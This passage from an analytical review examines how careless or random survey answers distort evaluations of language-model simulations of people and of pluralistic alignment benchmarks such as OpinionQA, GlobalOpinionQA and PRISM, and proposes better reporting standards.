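| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Interview and survey, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |

The fine-tuned model was a smaller, open model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes lower normalized scores from an earlier version of the study: 0.83 for interviews, 0.86 for interviews with surveys and 0.74 for demographics.

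Dividing every score by the same retest rate doesn't change the ranking of the models, but it does make weak scores look respectable. Guessing the most common answer for everyone gets 0.75, so a normalized accuracy of 0.76 is barely better than that baseline, even though it looks like three-quarters of the way to a perfect simulation.

The retest rate also isn't an upper limit on a model's accuracy, because both of the answers it compares are noisy. On the most evenly split kidney case, a model that knew each participant's usual choice would be right 86% of the time, while participants matched their own answers only about 79% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the model a normalized accuracy of about 1.09.

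If nobody's views really change, a retest rate of 79.5% on yes/no questions is compatible with a true ceiling anywhere from 79.5% to 88.4%. The ceiling is 79.5% if 41% of people answer by coin flip and everyone else gives the same answer every time they are asked. It is 88.4% if everyone departs from their usual answer 11.6% of the time.

The form of carelessness also matters. Suppose attentive people are perfectly consistent, a model correctly predicts everyone's sincere view on a yes/no question, and a fifth of all answers are careless.

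| Careless answers | Model's accuracy | Retest rate | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fifth of people click at random both times | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Everyone clicks at random one time in five | 90% | 82% | 1.10 |
| A fifth of people always pick the first option | 90% | 100% | 0.90 |

The last row assumes that half of the people who always pick the first option sincerely hold that view. Normalizing gives the perfect model the right score only when the same people click at random in both rounds. Even then, it overstates the accuracy of weaker models. A model that would be right 60% of the time with clean data scores 58% with the careless answers, and dividing by 0.90 raises this to 64%.

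Much of the inconsistency in Park and colleagues' data is probably wavering or real change rather than carelessness. Random guessing matched 35% of the answers, so someone clicking at random would change about 65% of their answers between rounds. Nearly a third of the participants would have had to click at random throughout both rounds to account for all the changes, which is unlikely among people who had completed a two-hour interview.

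Retest rates also differ between groups. The simulations based on interviews and surveys were 5.2 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted ideological group than for the worst-predicted, and participants' own consistency varied by the same amount. A model can therefore seem to represent one group poorly partly because its members answer less consistently.

### Models that predict the average person

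Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins," language models given a real person's answers to hundreds of questions and told to answer new ones as that person would. The test questions were mostly classic experiments on judgment and choice. Participants matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. The twins reached 71.7%, which is about 0.88 when divided by the participants' accuracy. Random guessing gets 59.2%, or 0.72 on the same measure. Its score is this high because near misses on rating scales earn partial credit.

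These scores can hide large errors in the distribution of answers. Only 4% of the twins refused the risky vaccine, compared with about 45% of the participants. About 45% of the participants supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used the same dataset to measure how well models predict a person's differences from the average. They subtracted the average answer to each question and compared what was left across the two rounds, which were typically about four weeks apart. Of the variance in these differences, 61.2% was stable. The language model explained 5.3% of the variance, or about 9% of the stable part. The twins therefore score 0.88 when the average answers are included and about 0.09 when they are subtracted.

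Noise in the human answers therefore explains less than half of what the model missed. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting other people's average answer was 1.1 to 2.9 points more accurate than using the language model. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality tests, where many models stayed close to what is typical of people in general.

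Park and colleagues' results are much better, with their fullest simulations beating the most common answer by 13.5 points. The subject matter probably explains part of the difference. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, the model's predictions accounted for 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten policy questions, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions. In Park and colleagues' economic games, no prompt-based simulation clearly beat the average. Models may therefore predict individuals' political and moral opinions better than most of the Twin-2K-500 results suggest.

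A model can satisfy distributional pluralism without predicting individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling a model's answers among the simulated people wouldn't change the overall distribution. In one dataset, Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human answers widened the typical spread of a model's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model then captured less than half as much of people's stable views on particular questions as it had before. This would appear as a clear improvement on a benchmark that scored only the spread.

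### Does noise explain why models exaggerate how traits fit together?

Language models often make people's traits and opinions look more closely connected than they are. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, argue that much of the exaggeration comes from noise in the human data. They gave models 816 Chinese participants' answers to 20 personality questions and had the models fill in nine other questionnaires as each participant. The correlations between traits in the models' answers followed the human pattern but were too strong. With Google's Gemini 2.5, they were about 1.42 times the human ones, so a human correlation of 0.30 would become roughly 0.43.

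Internal consistency, or how closely answers to similar items agreed, averaged 0.87 for the models and 0.75 for the humans. A standard correction estimates what the correlation between two scales would be without measurement error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(α₁α₂),

where α₁ and α₂ are the internal consistencies of the scales. If both are 0.75, the human correlations grow by a third and the ratio falls from 1.42 to about 1.07. Using the actual figure for each scale, Liu and colleagues found that the ratios for all the models fell to around 1.

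The correction probably goes too far. Liu and colleagues applied it only to the human data, and using the models' own 0.87 to correct their correlations too would leave a ratio of about 1.22. Internal consistency also comes from a single sitting, so a lasting opinion about one item counts as noise. Such opinions are common. In Ahn and colleagues' retest, most of the stable variance was specific to particular questions rather than due to a general tendency to answer high or low.

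Liu and colleagues tested the role of inattention more directly by removing fast respondents, which left 309 people. Correlations in this group were only 1.08 times those in the full sample, so haste seems to explain about a fifth of the exaggeration. Inattention could explain more if many of the slower respondents were careless too.

Park and colleagues' data allow a rough check of how much noise affects correlations between social and political attitudes. Correlations between pairs of survey questions had an average strength of 0.12 for the participants and 0.36 for simulations based on demographics. Participants' retest correlation on questions with ordered answers was 0.76. Correcting for this noise raises 0.12 to only about 0.16. Noise in the participants' answers can therefore explain perhaps a sixth of the gap, and the rest comes from the models exaggerating the correlations.

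### Carelessness that a retest misses

Someone who picks the first option every time a survey is repeated gives perfectly consistent answers, even without reading the questions. Where those answers differ from other people's, they look like stable disagreement in a retest. The same is true of people who habitually answer yes.

On consensus items, even random clicking can look like a lasting opinion. Suppose every attentive person says no to a question and 10% of people click at random in both rounds. Then 5% of the answers in each round are yes, all of them careless. Anyone who said yes the first time is a random clicker and has a 50% chance of saying yes again, compared with about 3% for someone who said no. The stable share is therefore 47%, although nobody sincerely says yes. Careless people differ from attentive ones in both sets of answers, which also causes the false link between excusing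 cruelty and excusing theft. The easy kidney cases showed no such pattern, which suggests that their few odd answers were occasional slips.

People who remember their first answer may also repeat it to seem consistent, which can hide instability. Waiting longer before repeating the question reduces this problem but leaves more time for real changes of mind.

Finally, careless respondents may not return for later rounds. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first round of Twin-2K-500, 451 (18%) did not finish the fourth. If 10% of the original group had been careless and half of them had left, only about 6% of those who remained would be careless. This dropout doesn't bias the twins' normalized scores, because the answers they had to predict came from the same people who completed the retest. But it matters when researchers apply a retest rate from another study to a survey that asked everyone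 once, since many of that survey's respondents might not have returned for a retest.

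## Alignment benchmarks and the human data they score against

In the studies described so far, careless answers made up about 1% to 30% of the data. Published alignment scores are based on a handful of surveys, so the reliability of the scores depends on where those surveys fall in that range.

### Who answered the questions

OpinionQA uses answers from Pew's American Trends Panel, which people can't volunteer to join. Since 2018, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), Pew has mailed invitations to randomly chosen home addresses, where the adult with the next birthday takes part. Pew recruited earlier members through random phone calls. Members earn $5 to $20 per survey, so they have some reason to rush, but they can't sign up twice or claim to be young to get past a screening question.

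Pew Research Center invited 5,602 members to a survey in August 2026, and 5,169 finished it. Pew removed three of them after checking for people who left very many questions blank or always chose the first or last answer. Earlier that year, it removed eight people from a survey on home energy after the same checks (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Three in 5,169 is 0.06%, but random clickers would pass both of these checks, so the true rate is surely higher. In probability panels, 1% to 2% of people said yes to at least ten of 16 unrelated questions, which is a better guide. If 2% of answers were random clicks, a model that exactly matched the views of attentive people would still score only 0.991 under OpinionQA's formula, and 0.975 under GlobalOpinionQA's, on the consensus item about hurting animals.

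Dropout probably keeps the rate of careless answers low. Only 40% of the people who agreed to join the panel were still active in August 2026, and those who stay are presumably more conscientious than those who leave. But dropout also contributes to a cumulative response rate of only 3%, and weighting may not correct for all the differences between the people who stay and other Americans. For small groups, sampling error is a bigger problem than carelessness. The August survey included 252 people born in 2001 or later, which gives a margin of error of 7.5 points, while careless answers from 5% of them would change any answer's share by at most 5 points.

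Outsiders can also check Pew's data person by person. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), for example, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues simulated 500 of the 10,221 people who had answered one of the panel's surveys.

GlobalOpinionQA combines the World Values Survey with Pew's international polls, but gives only each country's answer shares. Most checks for careless responding need one person's answers to many questions, so a researcher would have to go back to the original surveys to run them. Another benchmark, WorldValuesBench, keeps the individual World Values Survey answers.

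The seventh wave of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025, *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*). Interviewers conduct most of it face to face. That makes random answering awkward, but it doesn't stop people from agreeing out of habit, and an interviewer in a hurry can invent answers. No single contamination rate could describe all 66 national surveys. Differences in that rate between countries matter more than the average, because they create false cultural differences.

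The General Social Survey draws a random sample of US households. For most of its history interviewers visited them in person, but some of its data now come from the web. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) used a web-only follow-up to the 2022 survey, which kept 38% of the earlier respondents. Those who returned were probably more careful than average, so a rate of careless answers measured in the main survey might not apply to them.

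Datasets built from paid online volunteers are the most exposed to careless answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries, recruited through Prolific, talked with 21 language models and rated the replies, and each person's ratings are linked to a detailed profile. Holding a conversation takes more effort than ticking a box, which may deter the least attentive people, but participants can still rate replies without reading them closely. Other Prolific studies suggest a range of rates for careless answering. In the kidney study, at most about 2% of clicks by the strictly screened participants were random, while Arias and colleagues classed 4% to 10% of their participants as careless.

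| Human data | Who answered | Individual answers available | Likely share of careless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Randomly chosen US panel | Yes | 1–2% |
| GlobalOpinionQA | National samples | Only by going back to the surveys | Unknown, probably varies by country |
| General Social Survey | Randomly chosen US households | Yes | Unknown, probably low |
| PRISM | Paid online volunteers | Yes | 2–10%, judging by similar studies |

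Some newer sources are even riskier. Wu and Bodhwani list the benchmark Demo-SafetyBench, which reuses prompts from DICES, whose creators marked 15% of the raters in one part of the dataset as low quality. Another source, ALPHA50M, infers the preferences of demographic groups from how people interact with advertisements. Wu and Bodhwani warn that engagement is not necessarily endorsement. Some interactions may also be accidental.

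### Evidence standards that leave out carelessness

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics that were public by October 14, 2026. Only 29 stated both the kind of pluralism they aimed for and the human population they measured it against. Some had more than one aim or population, which gave 38 combinations. Distributional pluralism, in which careless answers count in full, accounted for 18. Three of those compared models with a whole population, five with subgroups, and ten with countries. Less is known about careless answers in country data than in the other two kinds.

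The review's minimum reporting standard is that researchers should state their aim, the population, the sampling method, how they collected the human answers and obtained the model's, and which measure they used. For subgroups, they should also report the number of people and the uncertainty. The review treats the share of people giving each answer as an estimate that depends on the effective sample size, the weights, the wording, the order of the options and the time of the survey. When two models differ by less than this uncertainty, it advises repeating the comparison with other reasonable weights or groupings.

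The review doesn't mention careless answers. Kambhatla and colleagues don't either, although they discuss sampling bias, question wording, changes over time and people's wish to give respectable answers as weaknesses of survey data. A benchmark could therefore meet all these standards even if a tenth of its answers came from people who hadn't read the questions.

This gap would be easy to close. Researchers who already repeat a comparison under several weightings could also report its flip point, the rate of carelessness at which the ranking of the models changes. It would also help to follow two of the review's other recommendations: keeping individual answers, even when the main result is about countries, so that later checks are possible, and collecting repeated answers from the same people to allow a retest.

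According to the review, another problem is that benchmarks with different names can share a source. SubPOP, a training set, and OpinionQA both draw on Pew's panel. A model trained on one and tested on the other could score better partly because it has learned panel members' response habits, such as favoring the first option. Testing the model on new questions would not reveal this if the same people had answered them.

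### Gains from matching the spread

Several recent papers raise alignment scores by adjusting how widely a model spreads its answers. The simplest way is to change the temperature. A language model gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number above 1, the temperature, makes the probabilities more even without changing which option is most likely.

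*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) applied this to Llama-3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, on OpinionQA's 1,506 questions. One method used a single temperature for every question. Another trained the model on the human answer shares for 70% of the questions and tested it on some of the rest.

| Method | Average Wasserstein distance from the human answers |
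|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Trained model, on test questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

The method in the last row sets each question's temperature from the human answers to that question, so it can't be used on new questions.

The model adjusted with a single temperature seems to have done only about as well as a guess that gives every option an equal share. Suh and colleagues found that such a guess is on average 0.178 away from the human answers on OpinionQA. The comparison is rough because they measured answers from subgroups rather than from the whole country. The trained model clearly did better than the equal-share guess.

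The distance between the observed answers and the sincere ones limits how much of these gains could come from matching careless answers. Scoring against the sincere answers would change any model's distance by at most that amount, and the difference between two models by at most twice that amount. If Jo's distances are on the same scale as Suh and colleagues', and 2% of the answers are random clicks, the difference could change by at most about 0.007. At least 0.043 of the 0.05 gain from temperature and 0.083 of the 0.09 gain from training would then remain. With 10% random clicks, the limit would be about 0.04, which could remove most of the gain from temperature but less than half of the gain from training. The 2% figure is more realistic because OpinionQA uses Pew's panel.

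Kambhatla and colleagues used a slightly more flexible adjustment, a regression that estimates the typical human share for a given predicted share. Each answer option supplies one data point, which pairs the model's share with the human share. For example, if a model gives an option 60% and only 25% of people chose it, the data point is 60% paired with 25%. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted the regression to many such pairs. They then applied the regression to new questions and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Across 15 models and three surveys, the adjustment improved alignment in 94.8% of the settings, by 16.3% on average.

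One to ten questions with known human answers were usually enough to fit the regression. From so few examples, it can learn how evenly people tend to spread their answers, but little about what they think on any particular topic. The World Values Survey results are consistent with this. On the answers of people with high incomes, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 and Mistral Large scored 77.1, 66.0 and 74.3 out of 100 before the adjustment. Afterward, all three scored 82.2, and they also tied for people with middle incomes and for people with low incomes. Most likely, the regression had stopped using the models' predictions and was giving every option the same share. The test set for this survey had only about four questions, so an even split could easily score best.

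If that explanation is right, careless answers also raise the even guess's score slightly, because random clicks bring the human data closer to an even split. If random clicks made up 10% of the answers, the guess that scored 82.2 would score only about 80 against the sincere answers. That is still higher than the models' original scores, so most of the improvement comes from correcting models that were far too confident.

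More accurate predictions of individuals' answers do not always bring the spread of predicted answers closer to the real one. Huang and Lee gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 people, and had the models predict each person's answers to two questions about vaccines. They tried six prompts. One style addressed the model casually as the person, and another presented the person as a formal survey record.

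For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the formal style raised agreement with individuals' answers about federal oversight of vaccine safety, but moved the overall distribution 0.036 further from the human one. The measure of agreement was weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Weighted kappa can rise when predictions become more spread out, even if the errors don't shrink. Here it rose because the predictions spread out, while the average squared error grew slightly.

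This worsening was an exception. Huang and Lee found 17 clear changes in distance, and 15 were improvements. Careless answers are unlikely to have caused the worsening. On this question, 43% of people chose the first of three options, 38% the second and 19% the third. By the same reasoning as for Jo's results, random clicks would have to exceed about 7% of the answers before the worsening could actually be an improvement.

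All of these limits are calculations from published averages. To measure the effect directly, a researcher would need a dataset that still contains everyone who failed an attention check, and would score the same models against all the answers and then against only the answers of people who passed. Removing the same number of people at random would show how much of any change comes from the smaller sample. The researcher would also need to reweight the remaining answers, since careless people tend to be younger. DICES-350 would be a convenient start because it keeps the answers of the raters its creators distrusted.

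Comparing a method's gains across questions would also help show whether it has learned something about opinions or only copies careless answers. A method that copies careless answers should gain most on questions where people nearly all agree, by giving more probability to options that attentive people avoid. It shouldn't get better at predicting how one group differs from another, unless carelessness differs between the groups. A method that has learned something about opinions should improve both on questions with near-agreement and at predicting group differences, and it should keep its advantage when a survey reverses the wording of its questions.

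### Models that answer too much alike

Researchers often find that a model's answers vary less than people's do. Careless respondents could produce this result by adding spread to the human data, and the effect can be large when the measure is variance. On the consensus item, if 2% of answers are random clicks, a model that matches attentive people perfectly has only 79% of the variance in the human data. At 10% random clicking, it has 43%, and an evaluator would conclude that the model had failed to reproduce human differences. On the polarized item, the same 10% would make a perfectly matched model look slightly too varied. Reports that models vary too little on near-consensus questions are therefore weak evidence, even when the human answers come from a good panel.

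But careless human answers can't be the whole explanation, because models also concentrate their answers when no human data are involved. Meister and colleagues gave models the exact probability that a biased coin would land on heads, then had them simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "H" and "T" were often far from the stated ones. The models came much closer when they wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the probability in words, so they had the right information but didn't sample a single flip according to it.

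The same gap appears with opinions. Adjusting GPT-4's temperature cut its average total variation distance from the human answers from 0.550 to 0.273. Unlike Jo's adjusted model, it then did considerably better than an even guess (0.363), so its ranking of the options must have contained information about people. The adjustment helped Llama 3 70B much less, cutting its distance from 0.495 to 0.469, which was still worse than the even guess.

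Models similarly show too little variety when they simulate laboratory experiments. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) had models repeat nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models usually reproduced an experiment's main effect but missed how widely people's decisions varied, including the extreme choices and the separate clusters. Changing the temperature and other sampling settings narrowed the gap fairly consistently, while having the models reason step by step helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Several research teams had collected the human data under controlled conditions, so mass random clicking is unlikely to explain the wider human variation. Some of that variation was surely error, but errors in ordering stock are part of the behavior the simulation is supposed to reproduce.

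One of Huang and Lee's vaccine questions shows how to calculate an upper limit on the effect of careless answers. People rated the statement that vaccines are safe on a five-point scale. The variance of GPT-5.4-mini's predictions was 26% of the variance of the human answers, and the model never predicted the neutral option, which 26% of people chose. Only 4% of people disagreed with the statement. Random clicks would land on one of the two "disagree" options 40% of the time, so at most 10% of the answers can have been random. Those clicks would account for only 2 of the 26 percentage points on the neutral option. Removing them would lower the human variance by about a quarter, and the variance of the model's predictions would still be only about 35% of what remained.

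Careless people who prefer the midpoint could account for more of the neutral answers, but they would have to make up about a quarter of the sample to explain them all, which is hard to believe of people who came back for a second survey. Huang and Lee suggest that many people choose "neither agree nor disagree" because they have no opinion, and cite earlier research that found this on less prominent issues. If so, a model that infers an opinion from each person's profile would leave out the people who don't have one. Having no opinion is a sincere answer, and a model scored on a benchmark of human values should reproduce it.

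Some of the missing variety comes from researchers using the models to predict each person's most likely answer, which leaves out the less likely ones. The same happens with an ordinary statistical model. Huang and Lee also fitted one to the same personal details, and its predictions had 71% of the human variance on vaccine safety and 83% on federal oversight. GPT-5.4-mini's 26% is far too low for this to be the full explanation.

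Careless answers also can't explain errors in a particular direction. On vaccine safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% of people would disagree, more than eight times the share who did, while GPT-5.4-mini predicted that nobody would. On federal oversight, 43% of people had a great deal of confidence, but the three models predicted between 5% and 28%. Random clicks pull the human answers toward an even split among the answer options, so the sincere share was probably a little above 43%, which would make the models' errors slightly larger.

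Careless answers also do not easily explain why models represent some groups poorly. All three models predicted Republicans' answers on vaccine safety less accurately than Democrats'. The average error for Republicans was 1.4 times the error for Democrats with GPT-5.4-mini and 2.7 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Republicans in this sample answered more carelessly than Democrats, that could have contributed to the gap for every model. But all the models were scored against the same human answers, so the difference between 1.4 and 2.7 must come mainly from the models.

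Jo's other experiment used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. For about 30% of the questions, Llama-3.2 1B produced none of the answers that people had given. Random clicking can't produce such answers, because people answered in their own words. Training on other questions from the show reduced the figure to 20%, but Jo found that it also damaged the model's creative abilities. The model is very small, so a stronger one would probably fail on fewer questions.

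### Forecasting a survey and representing values

Whether a model should reproduce careless answers depends on what it is for. Huang and Lee state that they want to predict the answer a person actually selected, even if the person was torn or unsure. That is a reasonable aim for a model used to plan surveys. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the average answer to the consensus item with a given precision. The number of people needed is proportional to the variance, which is 0.36 among attentive people but 0.83 if 10% of respondents click at random. A researcher who relied on a simulation that left out the careless people would recruit fewer than half as many people as the survey needs.

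Representing what people value is a different task. In that example, 5.8% of the recorded answers agree that hurting animals for fun is fine, but only 2% of attentive people agree. A model that has learned the 5.8% figure will give too high an estimate of how many people hold this view.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* goes further, arguing that when annotators "legitimately disagree", the distribution of their labels is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. In its experiments, training on the full distribution instead of majority labels reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human labels by an average of 32%. It also strengthened the correlation between the models' uncertainty and human disagreement across items by an average of 61%. The second result is more convincing, because a model that had only learned a constant amount of noise would not be more uncertain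 on the items that divide people.

However, the argument depends on the word "legitimately". One of its three datasets, on politeness, averages 6.7 labels per text, so a single careless label makes up about 15% of the target. Treating that distribution as the truth gives the careless label the same weight as any other. In another of the datasets, which has 100 labels per item, one careless label makes up only 1% of the target, but a fixed share of careless annotators distorts the target just as much as it would with fewer labels.

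Wu and Bodhwani draw a related distinction between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on it. An assistant might deliberately give more room to a neglected view, even if it knows how few people hold it. Careless answers raise a problem before that decision, because what people believe and what a survey will record are separate questions of fact.

Researchers usually use ceilings suited to forecasting survey answers. Ahnert and colleagues call theirs "achievable alignment". For groups, they resampled the human respondents, as Suh and colleagues did. For individuals, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, to predict people's answers from the same personal details that the language models received. Both limits are sensible for a forecaster. But the first largely leaves out the effect of careless answers, so a model that accurately represented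 sincere opinion could still fall short of it. Careless answers lower the second ceiling, because a person's age and party don't help predict a random click.

Even a forecaster may not want the noise from a particular survey. Jo gives the example of a Californian who wants to know how a ballot measure will do. A model trained to copy careless poll answers could forecast the election badly even if it predicts the poll well, because those answers are not votes. The noise also varies between surveys. What a model learns about noise from Pew's panel, where perhaps 1% to 2% of answers are careless, would be a poor guide to an opt-in poll where 15% to 30% of young people may be answering carelessly.

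The best solution in principle is to model attentive people's views separately from careless answering. A model of those views can forecast any survey once someone adds an estimate of that survey's carelessness, whereas a model of only the mixture is much harder to adapt to a different survey.

In practice, sincere opinion is a harder target to score against than recorded answers, because anyone can check a forecast of a survey against the survey, while a claim about sincere opinion always rests on assumptions about who was careless and how they answered. For contested questions on a good panel, the two targets are close enough that scoring against the recorded answers is fine. On consensus questions answered by paid volunteers, the two can differ widely, and a high score against the recorded answers shows only that a model can forecast the survey.
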